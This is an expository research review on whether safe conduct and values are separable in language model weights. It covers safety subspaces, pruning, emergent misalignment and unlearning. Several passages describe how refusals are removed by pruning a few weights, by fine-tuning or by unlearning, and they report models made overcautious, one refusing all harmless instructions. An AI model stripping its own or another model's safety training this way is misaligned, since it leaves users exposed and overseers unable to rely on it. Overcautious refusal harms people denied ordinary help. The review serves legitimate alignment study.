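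Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, compared the effects of fine-tuning instead of which weights it changes. They used six models that, like CLIP, match images with text. For each of eight tasks, they made a table with one row per image and one column per caption, and recorded in each cell how much fine-tuning changed the match between that image and caption. These tables have the same shape for every model.

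Different models trained on the same task had an average cosine of 0.47 between their tables, compared with 0.23 for one model trained on different tasks. So a task changes different models in partly similar ways, although two tasks involving satellite photos had a higher cosine, 0.57, within a single model. Still, Park and Cho could edit a model to reproduce the changes recorded in two other models, one for each of two tasks. The edited model gained 80% and 74% as much accuracy on those tasks as it did from its own tables.

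This evidence comes from image models and ordinary classification tasks, so it may not hold for values in language models. It also covers only effects, so two models could have identical tables while storing the task in quite different weights. But it suggests a way to compare models, because a row of an interference matrix also records effects, with the same columns for every model. If training on bad medical advice gave similar rows in Qwen and Llama, after adjusting for the training's overall strength, the relationships between the behaviors would be less likely to be an accident of one model's weights.

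### What can a weight direction say about storage?

If adding a vector makes a model more honest on new subjects, and random vectors of equal size do not, then that change in the weights is enough to alter honesty in that model. If refusal and coding skill also stay the same, honesty is separable from them to some extent, which is evidence against diffuse storage. Both results can occur even when the vector changes weights in every layer, as most task vectors do.

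To find a location, an experimenter could add only one layer's part of the vector, and then everything except that part. Both tests are necessary because the parts can interact. In the example with s = u · a, adding both parts raises the score by 3, but adding either alone raises it by only 1, so testing them one at a time would leave a third of the effect unexplained.

Such tests still find only one way to change the behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models whose weights experimenters had edited to build in a steering direction. Later fine-tuning could bring back much of the old behavior, yet it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. It changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but mostly in ways that didn't undo the edit. The weights could evidently produce the old behavior in another way,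 which the edited direction would not have revealed.

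## Can safe conduct be separated from general ability in the weights?

If a model's safe conduct were stored separately in the weights, a developer could protect it while training everything else. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it is. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, find no set of directions in the weights that is specific to safety. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, find a tiny set of weights whose removal prevents many harmful answers and leaves most abilities intact. In both studies, safe conduct mainly means not giving harmful answers to harmful requests, which is much narrower than honesty or concern for others.

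### The search for a safety subspace

Some methods for protecting a model during fine-tuning assume that post-training changed the weights along particular "safety directions". Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in two Llama models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its post-trained version. For each weight matrix, they then sorted the difference into perpendicular directions, starting with the one that accounted for most of the change. The top k directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, form a candidate safety subspace. If later fine-tuning changes the matrix by Δ, the part of that update inside the subspace is

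Δ_inside = UUᵀΔ

and the rest, Δ − Δ_inside, lies outside it.

They fine-tuned the post-trained models on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful exchanges. The candidate safety subspace contained about the same share of both weight updates, and no more than a random subspace of equal size did. A subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful update than of the math update.

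Next, they kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the resulting models. The table shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect remained when the subspace had a quarter of the possible directions. For example, full math training raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 47% to 61%, and the part inside the top directions raised it to 53%, which is 43% of the full gain.

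| Model | Math gain, top directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harmfulness, top directions | Rise in harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions make any training more effective, whether useful or harmful. This fits the two smallest models well. In the other three, the top directions favor harmfulness more clearly than math. The math gains in these three models were only 7 to 11 percentage points, so rounding alone could shift the shares noticeably, but a weak link to safety is still possible.

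The team also tried to remove harm from a mixed update. They fine-tuned the models on data that was 80% math and 20% harmful, then discarded the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Discarding the top directions lowered accuracy more than discarding random ones did, and it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

A safety subspace could still exist somewhere else in the weights. Post-training makes a model safer and harmful fine-tuning makes it less safe, so if both worked through the same subspace, their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the math update. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap much as Nadaf did for persona subspaces. The post-training and harmful updates never had the highest overlap of the three pairs in any layer of any model. The math and harmful updates usually overlapped most, which could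 be partly because both started from the same post-trained model and used the same training settings.

Since ordinary post-training teaches much besides safety, they repeated the tests with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe replies. The results were similar, and this time the math and safety updates overlapped most. But these models still weren't very safe, so their updates are a poor place to look for safety directions. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 4.27, compared with 3.54 for the version trained on safe replies and 1.74 for the developer's own post-trained version.

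### Removing single weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that safety depends on a small part of the weights. They scored every weight in two Llama 2 chat models by how much its removal would change the loss on refusals of harmful requests. Removing the top-scoring weights from the 7-billion-parameter model stopped it from refusing harmful requests, but also lowered its average accuracy on general tests from 58% to about 35%. They then scored the weights on ordinary instructions as well, and kept the ones that mattered for those instructions. With this change, removing less than 3% of the weights made the model answer nearly all harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 50%.

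Orgad and colleagues adapted this method to look for the weights that a model needs in order to *produce* a harmful answer. For a weight w and the loss L on a set of harmful answers, the importance score is

I = w · ∂L/∂w

Removing the weight means changing it by −w, so the loss changes by about −I. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.02, then I is −0.01, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.01, which makes the harmful answers less probable. The weights with the most negative scores therefore do the most to support harmful answers, while weights with positive scores make them less probable. Wei and colleagues had ignored the sign, which mixes the two kinds of weight.

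The team scored the weights a second time on ordinary instructions and again spared the important ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, they removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. In the 14-billion-parameter model, that is about 70,000 to 140,000 weights.

With refusal bypassed, removing the weights reduced harmfulness on the requests used to tune the method by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one, at settings that lowered trivia test scores by no more than 5 percentage points. The effect was weaker on a separate set of requests, where Llama's harmfulness fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Qwen models still scored 0.13 and 0.46. So the removed weights are important for harmful answers, but the models can still give some harmful answers without them.

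The models kept most of their abilities, including coding, math and factual knowledge. Their ability to follow instructions declined the most, because they became too cautious. Llama refused 70% of a set of harmless finance questions, up from 2%. The smaller Qwen model still answered most of them but began with an apology 73% of the time.

Removing random weights of similar sizes from the same parts of the network had almost no effect on harmfulness or ability. Removing the weights ranked just below the targeted ones had a smaller effect on harmfulness. In the most informative control, Orgad and colleagues used the same method to remove the weights that supported correct trivia answers, and harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. The method therefore doesn't make every ability look separable.

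#### Is there one mechanism for all kinds of harm?

To find out whether different kinds of harm share weights, the team selected weights using one category, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech. They excluded examples that belonged to both. Removing weights found with one category substantially reduced harmful answers in nearly all the others. The sets of weights selected for different categories also overlapped with each other, but they shared almost no weights with the set for trivia.

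This looks like evidence of a single mechanism for harmful answers, though the shared weights might instead help a model answer on sensitive subjects, whether or not the answer would do harm. Training had taught the models to refuse requests in all of these categories. The new caution about harmless financial questions suggests that this refusal training matters, since models also learn to refuse some financial requests.

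#### The effect of alignment training

Harmful answers were easier to separate from ability in models that had received safety training. With refusal bypassed and a loss of at most 5 points on trivia allowed, the best setting reduced harmfulness by 48% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92% in the instruction-tuned version. The Qwen base models were an exception, with a reduction of about 93%, but they already refused some harmful requests.

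The developers of OLMo-3-7B published versions from successive stages of training, so the team could see when the change occurs. After the model learned to imitate example replies, removing weights reduced harmfulness by only 39% with refusal bypassed, even when the team allowed a 10-point loss on trivia. The reduction was 94% after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, and 96% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

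Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training concentrates the mechanism for producing harmful answers in fewer weights, but they note that they had no controlled comparison between safety training and other training of the same length. The OLMo stages differ in method and data as well as in how much they teach about safety, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause. If separability depends on training, a finding that safe conduct is separable in one model may not hold for another, or for the same model earlier in its training.

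### Producing, refusing and recognizing harm

Next, Orgad and colleagues compared removing the weights for producing harmful answers with removing the weights for refusal. They also tested whether the models could still recognize a harmful request and explain why it was harmful. "False alarms" in the table are harmless requests that the model called harmful.

| Model and weights removed | Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | Refusal | Quality of explanations (1–5) | Harmful requests recognized | False alarms |
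|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 0.55 | 85% | 4.6 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 8B, producing | 0.04 | 99% | 4.2 | 100% | 32% |
| Llama 8B, refusing | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 | 99% | 39% |
| Qwen 14B, none | 0.17 | 100% | 5.0 | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, producing | 0.00 | 100% | 3.9 | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen 14B, refusing | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 | 63% | 0% |

In the rows for intact models and for models without the producing weights, every column except refusal shows results with refusal bypassed. Without the bypass, these models often refused even to say whether a request was harmful.

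Producing harmful answers and refusing harmful requests show a double dissociation, because removing the weights for either ability damages it and spares the other. Removing the weights for producing harmful answers leaves the recognition of harm largely intact, although Llama then judges far too many harmless requests to be harmful and Qwen's explanations get worse. Recognizing harm therefore depends largely on different weights from those needed to write a harmful answer.

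The double dissociation is less conclusive than it looks, because the two sets of weights come from opposite ends of the same score. The producing weights most support harmful answers, and the refusing weights most oppose them. A single scale from refusal to compliance would give the same pattern, since removing the producing weights would move the model toward refusal and removing the refusing weights would move it toward compliance.

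However, other results suggest that refusing and producing harmful answers are not opposite ends of a single scale. When the team removed both sets of weights, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of refusing or complying. The two behaviors are also distributed differently among the layers. When the team used Wei and colleagues' earlier method to find refusal weights, removing them from five to seven consecutive layers eliminated refusal as effectively as removing them from the entire model. No comparably short range of layers worked for harmful answers. In Llama, the team had to remove the weights that produce these answers from half the layers, and in the Qwen models no consecutive half was enough. Refusal thus seems to block harmful answers from within a few layers, while the ability to produce them depends on few weights spread across many layers.

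Retraining on 30 harmful examples brought back much of the ability to write harmful answers, so most of the necessary knowledge must have survived the removal. But some of the new answers had the form of a harmful answer without any useful content.

### Do the same weights cause emergent misalignment?

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues looked for weights that allow a narrow fault to spread. They used Turner and colleagues' datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 further prompts and used its answers to score the weights. They then took the original model, removed the weights that most supported the bad answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples.

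Removing these weights beforehand reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and on all three subjects. The measure counted only misaligned answers about other subjects, so a model couldn't score badly just by repeating the advice it had learned. In most cases, removing weights found with one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Removing random weights of similar sizes had no such effect.

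The models still learned to give bad advice on the trained subject about as well as unaltered models did. The narrow fault remained while its spread shrank, as happened under Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on features but not after Nadaf's removal of a persona subspace. Since the weights were in the model before fine-tuning, the effects of narrow training must spread partly through existing machinery. The separation from ability wasn't perfect, because removing the weights found with extreme sports noticeably reduced coding skill in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

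#### Two faults with different bases

The team also removed the weights that support harmful answers before fine-tuning on the three subjects. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. If harmful answers and emergent misalignment came from a single store of harmful tendencies, removing those weights should have weakened both.

The two faults also differ in where the harm comes from. A model that answers a harmful request goes along with a user who wants something harmful. Emergent misalignment mostly appears in reply to innocent questions, so the model introduces the harm itself. Betley and colleagues had found the same division in GPT-4o's behavior. Removing weights adds evidence that the two dispositions have different causes inside the model.

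This result is only half of a double dissociation, because Orgad and colleagues don't report testing whether removing the emergent misalignment weights also reduces harmful answers to harmful requests. Some of the contrast could also come from removing different numbers of weights, since the team chose the cutoffs for each purpose separately. But that can't explain all of it, because the cutoffs for Llama were identical in two of the three subjects.

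### Can both studies be right?

The earlier model with three weights, all equal to 1, can reproduce both studies' main results. Here u stands for general ability, u·a is the score for harmful answers, and u·b is the score for math. Setting a to zero eliminates harmful answers and leaves math unchanged, as Orgad and colleagues found. But a training step that raises the harmful-answer score changes u and a equally, and a step that raises the math score changes u and b equally, so the two updates have a cosine of 0.5. If each product contained nine shared weights instead of one, the cosine would be 0.9. The updates would look almost the same, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, even though each behavior still had its own weight.

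The example also shows that a weight can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient, since harmful answers require a but a can't produce them without u. Orgad and colleagues make the same point about the weights they identified, since a model with all its other weights set to zero can't write anything sensible. Ponkshe and colleagues set a harder test, which requires a subspace that carries harmful training and little else. Safe conduct can fail that test and still depend on a small, separate part of the weights.

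#### Subspaces and single weights

The two methods also work at very different scales. In a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested contains 40 directions. Each direction can combine with any of the 4,000 inputs, so the subspace allows 160,000 independent changes. Removing 0.001% of the same matrix means removing 160 weights. A distinction that depends on so few weights could easily go undetected in the larger subspace.

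Their projection also restricts only what a matrix outputs, not which inputs it responds to. If a harmful answer and a math solution required similar outputs in response to different inputs, the two updates would look alike from the output side, but a method that distinguished the inputs could separate them.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, do distinguish the inputs. They record the inputs to each layer while the model processes refusals of harmful requests, find the main directions among those inputs and rewrite the weight matrix W in terms of them:

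W̃ = WU

Here the columns of U are the input directions, and multiplying W̃ by Uᵀ recovers W, so no information is lost. The researchers then freeze the 10% of entries in W̃ that matter most for refusal and fine-tune the rest. Changing coordinates can affect how well freezing works. In the earlier example with scores u + v and u − v, freezing either weight protects neither behavior completely, but in coordinates that follow the sum and the difference, each behavior has its own entry.

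After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B model failed to refuse 54% of harmful requests, averaged across plain requests and three kinds of rewording meant to get past its refusals. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced this to 34%, and freezing 10% of the new entries reduced it to 15%. The advantage of freezing the new entries was smaller in Meta's chat version of the model, where the rate was 21% after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% with original weights frozen and 6.9% with new entries frozen. Freezing the new entries also lowered that model's math accuracy by 1.4 points. Safety seems somewhat more separable in the new coordinates, but most of the benefit in the second model came from choosing what to freeze rather than from the coordinates.

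#### Existing weights and later training

The weights that a model's safe behavior depends on now may not determine how later training changes that behavior. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 50 ordinary instructions, and it then answered 91% of harmful requests. It still answered 91% when they froze, during fine-tuning, the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety. They suspect that fine-tuning created new routes around the original safety mechanism. Pruning and fine-tuning can therefore give quite different rows in an interference matrix without contradicting each other.

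Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer another reason why training could damage a small, separate part. Consider a weight x that matters for a new task and a weight y that matters for safety, both starting at zero, with the task loss

L = −x − cxy

At the start, the slope for y is zero, so training changes only x. As x grows to t, the slope for y becomes −ct, so y also moves, reaching about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, and training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage. The first step does no damage, so a developer who checked only that step would conclude that the task and safety were independent.

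This result applies to early training under idealized assumptions. Measuring the coupling c in a language model would have taken too much computation, so Springer and colleagues instead estimated how sensitive a model's safe replies were to weight changes in different directions, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights in the sensitive directions. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, bad medical and risky financial advice produced more of this movement than most of the harmless datasets did, and about as much as openly harmful data. The pattern wasn't clear with adapters. The measure also grows with the overall size of an update, so it may partly reflect which datasets changed the weights most.

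Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference between harmful and useful training, but they ranked directions by how much post-training had changed them, not by how sensitive safe replies were to them. The two rankings can differ a great deal, because a direction that post-training changed a lot may hardly affect safety, and vice versa.

#### Refusal training and character

Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and play the Assistant. An update containing all of this is likely to help with math, so the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found may be between ability and the Assistant's character as a whole. Orgad and colleagues isolated something much narrower, closely tied to the subjects a model has learned to refuse. That separation may not extend to the character's honesty or kindness, which neither study measured. Orgad and colleagues'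 experiment on emergent misalignment comes closer to character. A few weights again mattered a great deal, but they were mostly different from the weights behind harmful answers.

#### Model size

Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate harmful answers from ability in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and could do so only with significant side effects in the one with 7 billion. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion, so most of their evidence comes from models in which Orgad and colleagues' method might also have failed.

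An experimenter could apply both methods to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and measure how much harmful training and math training each change the weights behind harmful answers. If harmful training changed those weights much more, the updates would be separable after all, but at a finer scale than a subspace of 40 directions per matrix. If both changed them equally, the separation would exist in how the finished model uses its weights but not in how training changes them.

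## What do the side effects of unlearning reveal?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or behavior while keeping the rest. The training process determines which weights change, whereas Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove. Unlearning rarely affects only its target, and the damage to other knowledge and behavior adds rows to the interference matrix.

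### The forget set and the retain set

To make a model lose its knowledge of biology, an experimenter collects a *forget set* of texts about biology and a *retain set* of texts about other things. A simple loss is then

L = L_retain − λ L_forget

where L_retain and L_forget are the usual training losses on the two sets and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Because of the minus sign, lowering L makes the biology texts less probable. With this loss, the formula for one training step gives the change in the score for any other behavior B:

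s_B(θ′) − s_B(θ) ≈ ηλ ∇L_forget · ∇s_B − η ∇L_retain · ∇s_B

The first term is the interference from forgetting, which depends on how much the gradients for the target and for B overlap. The second term is the effect of the retain set, which can hide the first. If a model still knows chemistry after unlearning biology, the two subjects may be separate, or the retain set may have contained enough chemistry to repair the damage. Side effects on B are therefore easiest to interpret when the retain set doesn't cover B.

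A text can always become less probable, so this kind of training ruins the model if it continues too long. Some methods weaken the training signal once the unwanted text is much less probable than it was originally. The forget term also doesn't specify what the model should write instead, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice trains a specific new behavior.

### Removing refusals in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used unlearning to weaken a disposition, making Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B less likely to refuse requests in one domain. They did this at first without a retain set, and then tested the models on seven domains. The table gives the results for Mistral. Scores are the percentage of requests refused, except for bias and toxicity, where they are the percentage of answers that were not biased or toxic.

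| Domain | Before | After targeting cybersecurity | After targeting physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 |

Targeting cybersecurity also removed about a third of the refusals on physical safety, but left the bias score almost unchanged. Targeting physical safety lowered every score, and the cybersecurity score fell by as many points as the physical safety score. The same contrast appeared in Qwen, where targeting cybersecurity lowered refusals on physical safety only from 98% to 91%, while targeting physical safety lowered refusals on cybersecurity from 93% to 13%.

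Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about one point at most, partly because the team kept only versions of the models that had lost less than 3% on a sample of that test. Fine-tuning the models to comply with the same requests gave similar patterns, so the spread doesn't depend on the unlearning method.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but most of their scores measure refusal, and Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to stop refusing didn't become broadly malicious. The fall in the bias score looks more like a change in values, but a drop in refusal could explain it more simply. The bias questions describe an ambiguous situation and ask, for example, which of two people probably planted a bomb. The right answer is that the description doesn't give enough information to tell, so a model that has become less willing to decline a question will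 tend to guess.

#### What could the asymmetry mean?

One possibility is that cybersecurity refusals depend on a general tendency to refuse and also on a part of their own. Let u be the general tendency and c the special part, both equal to 1, with

s_safety = u and s_cyber = u·c

A training step of 0.1 that lowers s_cyber reduces u and c to 0.9, so s_cyber falls to 0.81 and s_safety to 0.9. Lowering s_safety to 0.81 instead requires reducing u to 0.81, which also lowers s_cyber to 0.81. For the same drop in the target score, the side effect is almost twice as large when the target is s_safety (0.19 rather than 0.1), although the inner product of the two gradients is 1 in both cases.

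The forget sets could also explain the asymmetry. They were about the same size for Mistral, but the cybersecurity requests came from a single benchmark and the physical safety requests from several. A more varied set of requests may be better at teaching a model to stop refusing in general. The two runs may also have changed the weights by different amounts. In Qwen, the team trained an adapter for cybersecurity but had to train all the weights for physical safety.

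The adapter had made Qwen's usual refusal wording less probable, but the model still tended to refuse in other forms, so the team switched methods. For example, when asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, the model wrote a short Python function that returned "False".

#### Does similarity inside the model predict the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original models' activations. They took 200 requests from each domain, recorded the residual stream at the end of each request, and found the main direction along which each domain's activations varied. They then measured the cosine similarity between one domain's direction and the activations for requests in the others. They used layer 5 because earlier work suggested that models begin to decide whether to refuse at about that layer.

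In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the physical safety requests, while the physical safety direction overlapped broadly with all the other domains. Refusals fell in the same pattern. Because the measure compares a direction from one domain with requests from another, it can also capture an asymmetry, which a cosine between two directions can't.

However, the match involves only two interventions, and the team doesn't give a correlation for it. The physical safety direction may also overlap with everything because the requests behind it were varied, in which case the forget set would explain both the similarity and the spread.

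#### Repairing the other domains

The team then added a retain set of harmless requests and of refusals from the other domains. After unlearning on physical safety, Mistral again refused 69.5% of cybersecurity requests, slightly more than it had originally, but its bias score recovered only to 56.5. Fine-tuning with the same kind of retain set worked better. Mistral refused only 28% of physical safety requests but 99% of cybersecurity requests, and its bias score was 96.

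So this model can refuse in one domain and comply in another, even though unlearning without a retain set reduced refusals in both. But the retain set may have taught it new refusals specific to each domain, so we can't conclude that the original model stored refusals for the two domains separately.

### Building the structure first

Interpretability researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep are more entangled, meaning that they share more structure inside the network. Earlier tests kept the model fixed and varied the forget set or the unlearning method. But if one forget set does more damage than another, its texts might be longer or harder as well as more entangled.

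Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles about biology could change only these reserved parts, and the researchers switched the parts off for a tenth of the other articles. These rules applied to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model.

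Before unlearning anything, they checked that the procedure had worked. On all three measures, activations on biology became more distinct from activations on other subjects as the amount of special training increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. They then unlearned biology in every model with three methods and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology.

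With two of the methods, loss on other subjects rose about a quarter as much in the least entangled models as in the most entangled model. One of these methods uses a loss like the one above, and the other redirects the model's activations. The third method pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on the retain set. With that method, loss on other subjects rose only 1.3 times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones, and the difference was within the margin of error.

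This is much stronger evidence than a correlation in a finished model, because the researchers set the degree of entanglement themselves and kept the data and unlearning methods identical. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too. The procedure also concentrates biology knowledge in a few known weights, which could itself make that knowledge easier to remove.

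The experiment shows that entanglement causes damage. Interpreting an interference matrix requires the reverse inference, from damage to entanglement, which is safe only after ruling out other causes. The third method also gave a weak result, so someone who had used only that method might have wrongly concluded that the six models were alike.

A similar experiment on values would be to train several small models in which honesty and refusal share different amounts of machinery, and then check whether the matrix shows how much they share in each model.

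### Can the texts alone predict the damage?

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three methods, and tested every resulting model on all 100 sets to fill a 100-by-100 matrix.

Unlearning did the most damage on the forget set, less on other passages about the same topic, and the least on other topics. In Llama, plain gradient ascent (training to raise the loss on the forget set, with no retain set) multiplied perplexity by 5.2, 3.8 and 2.4 respectively. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

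Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from features of the texts alone, such as the length of the passages and how close two sets were according to a separate, much smaller language model. On forget sets about topics they had not used to fit the predictor, the best version explained 53% to 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. The distance between the two sets was the most important feature.

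So a large entry in such a matrix may show that two sets of texts are alike but little about the particular model. Similar texts probably share structure inside most models, but we could have guessed that without unlearning anything. Entries that differ from what text similarity predicts are more informative. Finding them in the refusal experiment would mean checking whether requests about physical safety already resembled those in the other domains more than the cybersecurity requests did.

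#### Which facts survive?

Entanglement might also predict which of the targeted facts a model still reveals after unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, using facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They linked entities (people, places and things) that appear together in the source texts. They then gave each question a score that rises with the number of entities it mentions and with their closeness to the most prominent ones.

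Before unlearning, the models answered questions with higher entanglement scores more accurately (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). One unlearning method trains the model to continue the forgotten texts in generic ways. After this, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. The other method makes the forgotten texts less probable while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. After this, the models answered questions with higher scores less accurately, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25 across all eight combinations of model and subject.

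Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to raise or lower their scores without changing their meaning. After the first method, raising the score increased the rate of correct answers from 11% to 69%. After the second, it reduced the rate from 13% to 4%. They take this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference. But they changed only the wording of the questions, which could affect the answers in other ways. A question that names a specific bill instead of "the legislation" contains more clues, which could help a model that still has the fact. It also contains more of the names that the second method trained the model to avoid. Wybitul and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because they changed the model itself.

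### When the method causes the side effect

Representation misdirection, one of the methods Wybitul and colleagues used, changes a model's activations on the forget set so that it can't use what it knows. In one version, the loss is

L = a |h_forget − (h_forget,original + c v)|² + b |h_retain − h_retain,original|²

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is a fixed direction, c sets how far to move along it, and a and b weight the two terms. The first term pushes activations on the forget set along v, and the second keeps activations on the retain set where they were. Experimenters usually choose v at random.

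In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness. The forget set was hazardous material on biology and cybersecurity, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. The table shows how other behaviors changed.

| Measure | Model | Before | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a truthfulness test | Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
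| Correct answers on a truthfulness test | Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| Negative sentences labeled negative | Zephyr-7B | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Negative sentences labeled negative | Mistral-7B | 95.3% | 93.9% | 55.4% |
| Harmless instructions refused | Zephyr-7B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Harmless instructions refused | Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100.0% |

The models also lost most of the hazardous knowledge, as intended. When the team removed the truthfulness direction from the activations on the forget set instead of adding it, Zephyr's score on the truthfulness test fell to 26.1%.

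The change in truthfulness must come from the direction the experimenters chose, because the random direction removed the same knowledge of dangerous biology and barely changed truthfulness. The last column therefore doesn't show that the two are stored together. A retain set of encyclopedia text evidently doesn't stop the push from spreading to ordinary instructions, which look quite different from that text.

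A random direction isn't always harmless either. In one test with positive sentences, it made Mistral answer something other than "positive" or "negative" 93% of the time. Each row of the matrix should therefore average over several methods, or at least over several random directions.

### Finding side effects nobody was looking for

A matrix can show only the side effects that someone thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to suggest new columns. The original and modified versions of a model answer the same prompts, and another language model reads a sample of the answers and describes a difference between the versions. A separate language model then uses that description to predict which version wrote new answers. If its predictions are significantly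 better than chance, the difference counts as real. When the team secretly instructed one copy of a model to play a character, the procedure identified the character in every run.

They applied it to a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to unlearn Harry Potter. None of the 135 suggested differences on prompts about values and personality passed the test, so the unlearning had no detectable effect on values. On prompts that ask a model to complete a factual sentence, about 10 of 50 suggested differences passed. The unlearning had damaged other knowledge, making the model's answers about people and things in general slightly vaguer and less accurate.

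Editing knowledge had a different result. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B by altering its weights directly, and about 41 of the 135 differences on values and personality passed. The edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception and to favor dominance, though a standard yes-or-no test had shown almost no change. It also kept straying into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. A model that can't stay on the subject has suffered general damage, so its apparent change of values is weak evidence that facts and values are stored together.

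Another approach is to look for side effects inside the model. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) train a kind of sparse autoencoder jointly on the activations of the model before and after unlearning. They find the features that became stronger or weaker, and have a language model label them by subject. After three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters had unlearned hazardous knowledge, the labels predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which school and university subjects the models had become worse at.

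The method did less well on emergent misalignment. It scored 68% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained on insecure code, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The method's other reported scores imply that this test contained no negative cases, so a method that flagged every feature would have scored 100%. Kassem and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

### From knowledge to values

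Most of these experiments removed knowledge, and the results may not carry over to values. It makes sense that the damage from removing a fact fades with distance from its topic, but a value is supposed to apply to every topic. If unlearning dishonesty about medicine also reduced dishonesty about history, we would call that success rather than collateral damage. The informative side effects are therefore those on the model's *other* values and dispositions.

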